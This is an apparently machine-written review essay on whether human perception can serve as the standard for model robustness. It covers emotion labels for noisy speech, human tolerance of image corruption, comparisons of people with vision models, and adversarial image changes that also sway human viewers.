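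The cut-off should therefore depend on what the clips are for. A developer who just needs more training data might accept one wrong label in ten. Someone building a small test set might want fewer than one in fifty, which would rule out echo and fading too. Because no single cut-off can suit both, publishing the rates is more useful than publishing the two lists.

The sorting also combines the two scales. Speeding up a whole clip changed one scale in 13% of clips and the other in 3%. A developer who needs labels for just the second scale could treat faster speech as perception-retaining, since 3% is lower than the rate for echo. However, the versions of the paper differ on which scale had which percentage.

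A "different" answer doesn't always mean that the label is wrong, either. The models in the study predict only low, mid or high, and "mid" covers half a point on the five-point scale. Adding a laugh raised valence by 0.11 on average on the normalized scale, which is 0.22 or 0.44 points on the original scale, depending on the conversion used. A clip that goes from 4.0 to 4.4 sounds happier, but its label stays "high". The change rates are therefore an upper estimate of how many of these coarse labels a noise makes wrong, at least among the changes that the workers noticed.

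The paper advises developers not to change the speed of a whole clip by more than 5%, although the workers in its study heard only speed changes of 25%. A 5% change is surely safer than a 25% one, but the results would support a limit of 10% equally well.

### Studies in which noise did more damage

Other researchers have found that background noise makes emotions much harder to recognize. In *The Perception of Emotions in Noisified Nonsense Speech*, Parada-Cabaleiro, Baird and colleagues (2017) used recordings of six actors saying one nonsense sentence, "ne kal ibam soud molen!", in six different emotions. They added white, pink or brownian noise, which are steady hisses or rumbles that differ in how much low-pitched sound they contain. For each clip, 26 listeners picked an emotion from a list of ten.

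Without noise, listeners identified the emotion correctly 45.1% of the time. When the noise was slightly stronger than the voice (−1 dB), accuracy fell to 36.8% in brownian noise, 32.7% in white and 28.0% in pink. For hot anger, accuracy fell from 59.5% without noise to 23.1% in pink noise.

Sadness was the exception and held steady at about 59%, but this was partly because listeners chose sadness too often. In pink noise, they chose it 1.7 times as often as they heard a sad clip, compared with about equally often without noise. Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues suggest that noise hides the lively features of the other emotions, so the voice sounds subdued. If so, noise biases people's answers as well as making them less sure.

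In *Impact of Background Noise and Contribution of Visual Information in Emotion Identification*, Zhang and Ding (2022) played forty Mandarin speakers exclamations about half a second long and asked them to choose among four emotions. Babble, the sound of eight people talking at once, lowered their accuracy from 88.87% to 54.06%. The babble had about twenty times the power of the voice (a signal-to-noise ratio of −13 dB). When the listeners could also see the speaker's face, the babble lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

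Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings on emotion recognition*, tested babble at more ordinary levels. Dutch students who knew no Italian heard acted Italian sentences, eight for each of five emotions. On average they recognized 5.8 out of eight without noise, 4.9 at +2 dB and 3.2 at −5 dB. In the loudest babble they recognized anger best, at 5.9, while fear dropped to 1.5, about what guessing would give. Italian students did slightly worse than the Dutch at that level, so knowing the language gave them no advantage.

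This study also offers some reassurance about crowd workers, who listen wherever they are. Some of the Dutch students listened in a soundproof booth and others in a quiet cafeteria or study room, and overall the location made no difference to their scores.

These results seem hard to reconcile with change rates of 1–5%. In pink noise, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points among people who had heard the same clips clean, so at least 17% of their answers must have changed. Part of the gap comes from the majority vote. If three listeners each change their answer 17% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will change it on only 8% of clips. That is still well above the rates for rain and wind.

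Loudness accounts for some of the rest. In the study by Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, accuracy in pink noise rose from 28% at −1 dB to about 42% at +1 dB, close to the score without noise. At 10 or 20 dB, noise should have almost no effect, which is what Jaiswal and Mower Provost found. The two studies could conflict only at Jaiswal and Mower Provost's loudest setting, 0 dB.

Even that is uncertain, because the results table labels the three levels "−10dB", "Same" and "+10dB". If "+10dB" means the noise was ten times as powerful as the voice, it was louder than the worst babble in the Dutch and Italian study. People still heard a different emotion in only 3–4% of clips, so loudness would then explain very little.

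The kind of noise also matters. None of the background sounds in the crowdsourced study contained speech, and several, such as a ticking clock, have gaps in which the voice is easy to hear. According to *Evaluating the Relative Perceptual Salience of Linguistic and Emotional Prosody*, babble seems to be especially harmful to emotion perception. *Comparing Emotion & Word Recognition*, a course from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), describes an experiment with 24 young adults in which two-person babble hurt emotion recognition more than word recognition. But Nemiroff's *The Recognition of Emotion from Speech in Noise* found that emotion recognition declined less than word recognition as noise increased. The crowdsourced results for sounds such as rain, coughs and creaking doors therefore don't establish that background noise in general is perception-retaining, and they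 give developers no change rate for the sound of a crowded café.

The studies also differed in their tasks and speech material. Mistaking hot anger for elation is an error when listeners choose from a list of emotions, but it would not change an activation label, because both emotions are high in activation. Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues found that listeners could still tell excited voices from calm ones in noise, even though they confused individual emotions. IEMOCAP's actors speak real sentences, whose words can reveal the emotion, while nonsense speech and half-second exclamations lack those clues.

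### Hearing the clean clip as well

The most important difference may be that people in the crowdsourced study heard each noisy clip together with the clean original, so they could already know which emotion to listen for. In the three recognition studies, people judged each clip by itself.

Knowing what a recording says changes how it sounds. Researchers can degrade a recording until it is a harsh whisper that most people can't follow. If they then play the clear version, followed by the degraded one again, the words seem much clearer, although the degraded recording hasn't changed. *Cortical Measures of Phoneme-Level Speech Encoding Correlate with the Perceived Clarity of Natural Speech* used this procedure with ten-second pieces of audiobooks, and *Quantifying the Influence of Lexical Surprisal on Acoustic Speech Encoding* cites several earlier experiments in which people reported the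 improvement.

In *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses to noisy speech*, 21 adults rated how clear degraded sentences sounded. Reading a sentence made the speech clearer only when the sentence matched the recording. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, found that text helped most when people saw it before the speech, and that the benefit shrank once the text came more than about an eighth of a second after the speech began.

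Jaiswal and Mower Provost don't report whether the workers heard the clean or the noisy copy of a clip first. The clean copy is a strong clue, so hearing it first could have helped them hear the emotion through the noise, though it should have helped less if they heard it second.

The comparison isn't perfect, because these experiments tested recognition of words rather than emotions and used a much harsher distortion than rain. But the clean clip could also influence answers in a simpler way. A worker who hears the same woman say the same sentence twice, once with rain, may answer "same" because it is obviously the same recording. That answer tells us little about how the rainy clip would sound to someone who had never heard the clean one.

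Hearing both clips could have the opposite effect for changes in pitch and speed. A slightly slower voice may sound ordinary by itself but gloomier right after the original. Pairing might therefore make background noise seem less harmful than it is and changes in pitch and speed seem more harmful, which would exaggerate the difference between the two categories. This is speculation, but it fits the results.

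Judging clips alone is the better way to decide whether an old label is still correct. A label is stale if people would no longer give it to the altered clip, and people who hear such a clip in real life, like a call center worker on a bad line, have no clean copy to compare it with. Comparing the two clips is easier and catches smaller differences, but it measures something slightly different from what the label records.

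A study could compare the two methods directly by giving the same noisy clips to two groups, only one of which also hears the originals. A third group would rate the clean clips twice, to show how often people rate the same clip differently. A few hundred clips with loud rain, babble and altered pitch would be enough to show whether the low rates for background noise depend on having heard the original.

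## Measuring how much image corruption people tolerate

Sorting types of perturbation into two bins, perception-retaining and perception-altering, obscures how much their strength matters. A thin frost and a thick one would both count as "frost", even if people could see through only one of them. For photographs, researchers have used a finer measure. They corrupt pictures by many different amounts, test people on all of them, and find the point where people start to do worse. Up to that point the corruption is perception-retaining, so a model should keep its answer. Beyond it, more and more pictures stop looking like the thing named in the label.

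### A scale for visual change

Plotting people's performance against the strength of a corruption requires a measure of strength. The setting in the editing software, such as the amount of added brightness, is a poor measure because its effect depends on the image. The same increase in brightness that makes a car easier to see in a photograph taken at dusk washes out a car in the snow. Settings for different corruptions also have no common unit, so they can't be used to compare an amount of blur with an amount of frost.

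Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the picture. They start from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing score for image quality:

VIF = information a viewer could get from the altered image ÷ information a viewer could get from the original

The calculation treats a corruption as a mixture of fading and added noise at different levels of detail, and adds some further noise to represent the limits of human eyesight. An unaltered picture scores 1. Visual change is whatever has gone missing:

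visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual change runs from 0, when no visual information is lost, to 1, when all of it is. Some edits improve a picture and push its visual information fidelity (VIF) above 1, and these count as a visual change of 0. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. In its examples, a trace of frost scores 0.005, a heavier frost 0.71 and a very heavy one 0.96.

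The scale suits noise, blur, and changes in color or contrast. It doesn't work for rotation or for edits to an object's shape, because VIF compares the original and corrupted images location by location.

### Where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues chose eight image changes that could lead to accidents if they caused errors in a car's vision system. About 2,000 crowd workers saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not a car". For each kind of change, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs by varying amounts, and five people judged each original and each altered version. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This avoids a weakness of the listening study on emotional speech, where workers heard the clean clip along with the noisy one.

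To find the tolerated range, Hu and colleagues sorted the altered photographs by visual change, divided the scale into equal intervals, and calculated people's accuracy in each. They smoothed the results and looked for the smallest visual change at which accuracy was significantly worse than on the originals. They did the same for consistency, the share of answers that matched the answers for the original photograph.

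| Change to the photograph | Accuracy holds up to | Consistency holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of these limits are high. Frost can remove 84% of a photograph's visual information, as measured by VIF, before people get detectably worse at spotting a car.

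The contrast limits are far apart because people can change their answers without becoming less accurate overall, as long as the corrections balance the new mistakes. Frost is puzzling because accuracy can't fall unless some answers change. The likely explanation is that different people judged the clean and frosted versions. People sometimes disagree even about clear pictures, which makes a fall in consistency harder to detect.

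The limits also show that visual change doesn't measure difficulty, since people tolerate defocus blur up to a score of 0.98 but color jitter only up to 0.48. Each corruption therefore needs its own experiment with people. The limits depend on the pictures too; frost became a problem at 0.61 with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. The limits are more stable within one collection, where randomly chosen subsets containing 60% of the images gave similar curves.

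A problem with using statistical significance to set the limit is that the result depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose people spot cars in clean photographs 95% of the time. With 250 answers in an interval, a standard test detects a drop of a little over two percentage points. With 2,500 answers, it detects a drop of less than one point, so the limit would probably move down the scale even though people's eyesight hadn't changed. The limit marks where a decline becomes detectable, and just beyond it nearly all the original labels are still right.

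### Why all 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues used these limits to test 13 image classifiers against their two requirements, correctness-preservation (no loss of accuracy within the tolerated range) and prediction-preservation (no loss of consistency). Prediction-preservation requires a model's answers across the whole range to match its answers for the originals at least as often as they do when the images are barely altered, so agreement need not be perfect.

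No model met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many of the misses were small. ResNet50, the classifier that failed to recognize cars in several altered photographs, was 99.53% accurate on clean photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones. The shortfalls in accuracy were larger on CIFAR-10, between 0.8 and 8 percentage points.

The test is also nearly impossible to pass for a model that is already this accurate on clean photographs. The comparison for ResNet50 was so uncertain that the model had to score about one percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones to pass. Its accuracy on clean photographs was only 0.47 points below 100%, so even a perfect score on noisy ones would have failed at that level of uncertainty. The criterion for people was more lenient, because their range ended only when the data showed a decline, while a model had to show that its accuracy had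 not declined. The sizes of the shortfalls are therefore more informative than the number of failures.

### Comparing whole curves

Shen and colleagues compare people and models across the entire scale of corruption, so they don't have to choose a limit. They tested 14 corruptions on 7,718 crowd workers, who gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted photographs and 50,000 for originals.

Their task comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). A photograph appears for 200 milliseconds, a patch of visual noise replaces it, and the viewer picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The categories are broad because few people can name the hundred-odd breeds of dog that a standard classifier distinguishes. The short exposure and the noise limit how much the brain can revise its first impression. This makes the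 comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, though people might do better with more time.

For every corruption, people's accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. Shen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to people's results and another to each model's. The area under a curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale, with every amount of visual change counting equally.

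They then calculate two indices. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how close a model comes to matching people, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far it surpasses them:

HMRI = 1 − (area where people are ahead ÷ total area under people's curve)

MRSI = area where the model is ahead ÷ total area under the model's curve

Here is an invented example with flat steps in place of smooth curves:

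| Visual change | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30% | 45% |

The area under people's curve is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. The model's is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.69. People lead by 15 points over the first 0.8 of the scale, an area of 0.12, and the model leads by 15 points over the last 0.2, an area of 0.03. So

HMRI = 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.78 = 0.85

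MRSI = 0.03 ÷ 0.69 = 0.04

An HMRI of 1 means the model was at least as accurate as people at every point, and an MRSI of 0 means it was never more accurate than people.

Comparing only the two areas would let a model make up for mistakes on mild corruption by doing well on severe corruption. A model that scored 80% on the first part of the scale and 70% on the second would have the same area as people, 0.78. But its HMRI would be only 0.90, because it is less accurate than people on pictures they can easily recognize.

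HMRI is the more useful index for checking invariance. MRSI mostly credits correct answers on pictures that people find hard or impossible. Crediting such answers is fair for photographs but would make no sense for perceived emotion, where the right answer changes with what listeners hear.

### What ImageNet-C leaves out

Researchers usually test this kind of robustness with ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies each corruption at five preset strengths. Shen and colleagues divided the visual-change scale into 40 narrow bins and counted how many contained at least 20 of the benchmark's images.

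Coverage was highest for brightness (59%), followed by Gaussian blur (56%), defocus blur (54%), shot noise (46%), frost and Gaussian noise (44% each), impulse noise (38%), and motion blur and glass blur (33% each). Shen and colleagues raised coverage to at least 87% for seven of these nine corruptions by choosing settings at random from the full range. Shot noise and impulse noise reached only 59% and 64%, because those effects grow so fast that random settings rarely produce a mild version.

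Almost none of ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise have a visual change below 0.5. People do well in that range, so a model's mistakes there are the hardest to excuse. This gap can hide real differences between models. For example, two versions of a network called NoisyMix have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but the newer one is more accurate across the full range of visual change.

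### Noise and blur

Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks, none of which reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy with Gaussian noise. The best three, DINOv2 and versions of DeiT and ConvNeXt, were less accurate than people at lower levels of noise but more accurate once visual change passed 0.85. At that point people's accuracy is dropping quickly, while the networks can still use some of the information left in the image.

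The same three networks were more consistent than people over the entire scale. Part of this advantage is unrelated to noise, because a network, unlike a person, normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture.

People's curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise (Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse), and also across five kinds of blur, so Shen and colleagues suggest that one experiment could serve for a whole group. Unlike people, most networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise when the corruption was heavy. Geirhos and colleagues had found a more extreme case in 2018, in which a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise.

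People can't always name such noises correctly, either. In *DistortBench* (2026), annotators asked to identify the distortion in a picture got Gaussian blur right every time but white noise only 37.5% of the time. Naming a distortion is a different skill from recognizing the object behind it, but both results suggest that people pay little attention to the statistics of the noise.

Blur caused the largest remaining gap between people and networks. Part of the gap came from a lack of training on corrupted pictures. After Shen and colleagues gave a standard ResNet-50 a little extra training on about 12,000 pictures corrupted across the scale, its HMRI for accuracy on glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

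### Where newer models stand

These scores come from models that are several years old, and how models compare with people has changed quickly. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested three leading networks on twelve kinds of distortion. People did about as well as the networks on minor color changes and better on all the other distortions.

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Training on far more images improved the models most.

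Shen and colleagues presented their 2024 results as evidence of a larger gap. But the two studies conflict less than that suggests. Both found that people did better than models on blur and that models could beat people in heavy noise. The 2024 study also covers mild corruption, where models can fall far behind people but can't beat them by much.

Models trained on pictures from the web have also seen plenty of blur and noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The study compared 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 19 people in a laboratory who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

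The best model roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions, although people did better on the most severe version of the one that redrew the picture as bent vertical lines. On the other three (stickers, overlapping shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares), the best model was far ahead. Picking the best of 58 models for each condition and the best of 19 people favors the models somewhat, but not enough to explain leads that large. The short exposure used in earlier experiments can't explain them either.

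The pictures contained even more information than the models were using. After Li and colleagues trained one large model on the same six distortions, its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. So when people can't recognize an object, the picture may still contain evidence of what it is, in a form they can't use.

#### Matching accuracy, different mistakes

A model can be as accurate as people but get different pictures wrong. Researchers measure how closely the mistakes match using error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether two viewers get the same pictures right and wrong. A score of 1 means their mistakes fall on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance. Li and colleagues found scores between 0 and 0.4 when comparing models with people, and concluded that the best models reach their results differently from people.

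That conclusion is plausible, but the scores make it look stronger than it is. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets all 100. They agree on 80%, the same as expected by chance at those accuracies, so their error consistency is 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's score must fall toward 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A very accurate model will therefore look unlike people on this measure, however it works.

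A high error-consistency score can also be misleading. According to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), the models that score as most human-like still differ from people in which categories they mistake for which.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that such comparisons should group pictures by how hard people find them. They replace visual change with a score based directly on people's accuracy. They convert each accuracy *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and calculate

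score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average log-odds on clean images) ÷ standard deviation on clean images

If clean images correspond to 95% accuracy, distorted ones to 75%, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (1.10 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5, or about −3.7. The score works for any distortion, including rotation, and a given score always means the same difficulty. Its drawback is that it requires testing people first, whereas a computer can calculate visual change from the clean and distorted images.

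Xu and colleagues applied the score to the data from 2021 and found four groups of conditions. Models usually beat people in the easiest group, but people often did better than the models under strong blur. Xu and colleagues leave the hardest group out of their comparisons because people were only guessing, so there is no human judgment to match.

They also looked at the wrong answers people gave. Under moderate distortion, several people often made the same mistake about a picture, as if it now resembled some other object. Under severe distortion, their mistakes varied more. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a moderately distorted picture that may have acquired a new perceived label from a severely distorted one that has mostly just lost its old label.

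Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, made errors more like people's than the other models did, but people's errors were still more similar to one another's than to any model's. The vision-language models tested, CLIP and BLIP, are old.

Newer vision-language models still have trouble with some things people find easy. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that such models failed to read distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that people could still read. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% of questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The pictures in that exam aren't corrupted, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the best models can match people at recognizing objects in damaged photographs, but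 it does show that this finding doesn't extend to vision in general.

### When a changed object loses its name

All of these experiments corrupt the image without changing the object in it. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also changed the object. They used an image generator to create 30 familiar things (such as a chair or a moose), 30 combinations (such as a boar crossed with a toaster) and 30 entirely new things, and gave each of the 90 a made-up name. They then altered each one in 11 ways, such as removing parts, bending its shape or changing its texture, in up to 20 steps. This produced 19,176 images.

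Thirty people rated 800 pairs of images, each showing an original and an altered version side by side. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) to rate whether both images could have the same name. Three people rated each pair, for 2,400 ratings in all. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the same question. The correct answer is whatever people would accept, because a made-up name like "dax" has no other true meaning.

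Largely the same kinds of change lowered people's and models' ratings. Adding or removing parts lowered them the most, followed by bending the shape, while changing color or texture had much less effect. But the models' ratings stayed much higher. By the tenth step of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning that they rejected the name, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Ordinary robustness tests reward this fault, which is called excessive invariance.

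Some of the gap comes from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. It most often answered 3, and it answered 6 in 30% of cases. A model that agrees that two unrelated objects share a name will also accept a badly bent dax, whatever it has learned about daxes. They ran this check only on Qwen2-VL, so we don't know how much of the gap this tendency explains for the other models. The shared ranking of changes is more reliable, because a general tendency to agree would raise the ratings for all of them.

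Tür and colleagues inspected 100 of the more complex alterations and judged 18 to be faulty. The steps also aren't on a common scale, so ten steps of bending may change an image more than ten steps of new texture.

People tolerated more change in familiar objects than in new ones. By the last step, they rated the new objects about two points lower, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think a familiar kind of thing keeps its identity when its appearance changes. If so, no score calculated from the pictures alone could predict when people will stop using an object's name, because that depends partly on what they already know about the object.

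## How stable human perception is as a standard

People's answers in a perception study can depend on what they already know, how long they look, what the researcher asks and who takes part. The same perturbation could therefore be perception-retaining in one study and perception-altering in another. A model tested against the first study could then be marked wrong for agreeing with the participants in the second.

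### Noticing a change

A perturbation can be obvious and still be perception-retaining. For example, very few people hear a different emotion in a recording when someone coughs loudly over it. Yet some studies of altered images ask people only whether they can spot the alteration.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) asked 346 people to rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half the photographs were unaltered. The rest had been changed by one of six attacks, which are methods of changing a picture so that a model gets it wrong. Three attacks recolored the picture and three altered it with an image generator. Across the six experiments, average ratings ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for unaltered photographs and from −1.69 to −0.52 for altered ones. The researchers treat a gap of up to 0.2 between the two averages as negligible. The smallest gap was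 1.1, so people noticed all six attacks.

These ratings measure only how real the pictures look, not whether anyone would relabel them. Fazlija and colleagues treat the two separately in their definition of a successful attack, which requires that people's most common label stays the same and that the picture looks about as real as before.

A green lizard with lurid red patches has plainly been modified but is still a lizard. Another of the attacks, ACA, produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals and often made the main object look abstract. People rated ACA's pictures as more real than the most obvious recolorings (−1.16 against −1.69), although an abstract lizard seems more likely than a red one to stop being recognizable as a lizard. Ranking perturbations by how noticeable they are could therefore put them in the wrong order for a robustness test. The same problem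 could affect a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which asked people whether pictures had changed by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, but not what the pictures showed.

*SCOOTER* sets a tolerance and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger, which would be useful for labels too. A perturbation is perception-retaining only if almost nobody's label changes, and a small study that finds no change doesn't establish that. Suppose we accept a change rate of up to 5%. If people keep the original label for all of 20 randomly chosen items, the true change rate could still be as high as 14%. We need 59 items without a change to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

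### Small changes that sway people

Researchers once assumed that the small changes that fool image classifiers have no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with changes designed to fool ten networks at once. They first blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, to bring the networks closer to human vision. The changes were large for the field, at 32 brightness levels out of 255. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

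Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. Some of that drop may have come from the changes degrading the pictures, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same changes flipped upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 were less accurate with the upright changes than with the flipped ones. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might have to call an airplane a cat or a dog after it had been altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the answer that the change favored more often than chance.

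Elsayed and colleagues say these people made a mistake and the correct label hadn't changed, because someone with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. They had little evidence for this. They invited readers to look at the pictures in the paper, and surveyed 13 participants by email about a spider that people often took for a snake at a glance. A later test gave 50 people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. They got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the upside-down controls, so the changes caused a few errors even without a time limit.

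That test comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper's main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and each had about 390 participants. People saw two altered copies of one photograph, with no time limit, and picked the copy that looked more like a named thing. In one experiment, they might see an omelet altered toward "cat" in one copy and toward "truck" in the other, and pick the one that looked more like a cat.

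With changes of 2 levels, people chose the copy altered toward the named class 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that played no part in designing the changes did so 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two of the researchers, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The effect is real but tiny. It doesn't make the perturbations perception-altering, because people made few errors even at 16 levels when they had to say what a single altered picture showed.

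A slight shift in perception could matter more for labels with cut-offs, such as low, mid and high valence. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether slight perturbations can influence judgments of affective qualities, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

### Changes that do alter the label

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects by using different networks to design their changes. They used adversarial training, in which a network is trained on perturbed pictures until it resists small changes, and then searched for larger changes that would still disrupt the trained network. The 119 crowd workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab.

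Changes designed with an ordinary network barely affected the workers' answers. Those designed with an adversarially trained network led them to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. But the workers had no "can't tell" option, so if the pictures had become unrecognizable and everyone had guessed, 89% of the answers would also have differed from the original. A second experiment, in which each change aimed at a particular category, provides better evidence. Workers chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so they were seeing something new in the picture. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted their answers.

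These changes were also larger than "small" suggests. Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes with a length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of up to 30. By the same measure, two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 30 shifts each pixel by about 20 brightness levels out of 255, more than the largest change in the experiments with omelets. Random noise of the same length does not change people's answers.

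People can still serve as the standard, because when the label they perceive changes, the model's answer should change too. But the results show that testers can't assume a perturbation is perception-retaining just because it is small or because random changes of the same size are harmless. A tester who searches for the worst change within a norm bound needs people to judge the images the search finds.

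### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Adversarially trained networks can find changes that people see, but newer evidence suggests that they are a poor substitute for human judges. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four such networks confidently disagreed about its label. Sixty people in the United States then chose between the two labels. The networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other raters matched them at least 85% of the time.

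The networks' scores are not as bad as they sound, because the experiment's design forced the four scores to average 50%. Each picture was made for two networks that disagreed about it, so whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two matched it. The experiment could have shown that one network matches human perception better than the others, but it didn't. A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

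Fazlija and colleagues tried replacing their human raters with GPT-4o, now an old model. Like the human raters, it rated images from most of the attacks as modified, but it gave images from the subtlest attack an average score of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. A newer model might do better, but someone would first have to check its ratings against people's.

Reznik and colleagues report more encouraging results about human agreement. Their pictures were odd hybrids, some hard to describe, but raters still mostly agreed on which of two labels fitted better. That doesn't mean they would have named the same object without being given the labels.

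### A theorem about every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, argue that people must be vulnerable to small changes, because every way of sorting images into classes is. Their theorem covers all possible images of *n* by *n* pixels, most of which look like television static. Take any class that contains no more than half of these images, and any positive number *c*. The share of the class that keeps its label however someone alters *cn* + 2 pixels is less than

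2*e*^(−2*c*²)

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and *c* = 1.5, that means changing 338 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.7%. Fewer than 2.3% of the images in the class can withstand every change of that size.

In a space with many dimensions, almost everything inside a region lies close to its edge. The outermost 1% of the radius holds about 3% of the volume of an ordinary three-dimensional ball, but more than 99.99% of the volume of a ball with 1,000 dimensions. Each pixel adds at least one dimension to the space of images, so a small change can move most images in a class out of it.

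To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone who looks at images and either labels each one or leaves it unlabeled. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same one. If at least half of all possible images are static that nobody would label, the labeled images form a class small enough for the theorem. Changing a few pixels must then be enough to turn most of them into images the person would leave unlabeled. Their illustration works in the other direction, by adding something recognizable to an image. A line drawing of a parachute covers few pixels, but anyone can see it on top of a photograph or even static.

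I find the proof convincing, but I think it has little bearing on robustness tests. It counts every possible image equally, and photographs are such a tiny share of the images a person could label that all of them might be among the exceptions. It also shows only that a damaging change exists, not that frost or a passing lorry is likely to produce one. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues are better evidence about real photographs. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system aligned with people should be sensitive to the same small changes that people are, which a perceptual standard already requires.

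### What a majority vote hides

A practical problem with using human perception as the standard is that different people can give the same image different labels. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to make images that people would disagree about, mostly handwritten digits that could be, say, a 3 or a 5. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, about six for each image, and people clearly disagreed on more than half of the images.

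The disagreement came partly from consistent differences in how people see certain shapes, not just from carelessness. Wei and colleagues adjusted a network to predict the group's answers, then adjusted it further for one person. The second step raised its accuracy on that person's answers by about five percentage points, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. Wei and colleagues then used pairs of these personal networks to design digits that two particular people would read differently, and this worked better than chance. They report similar results with natural photographs.

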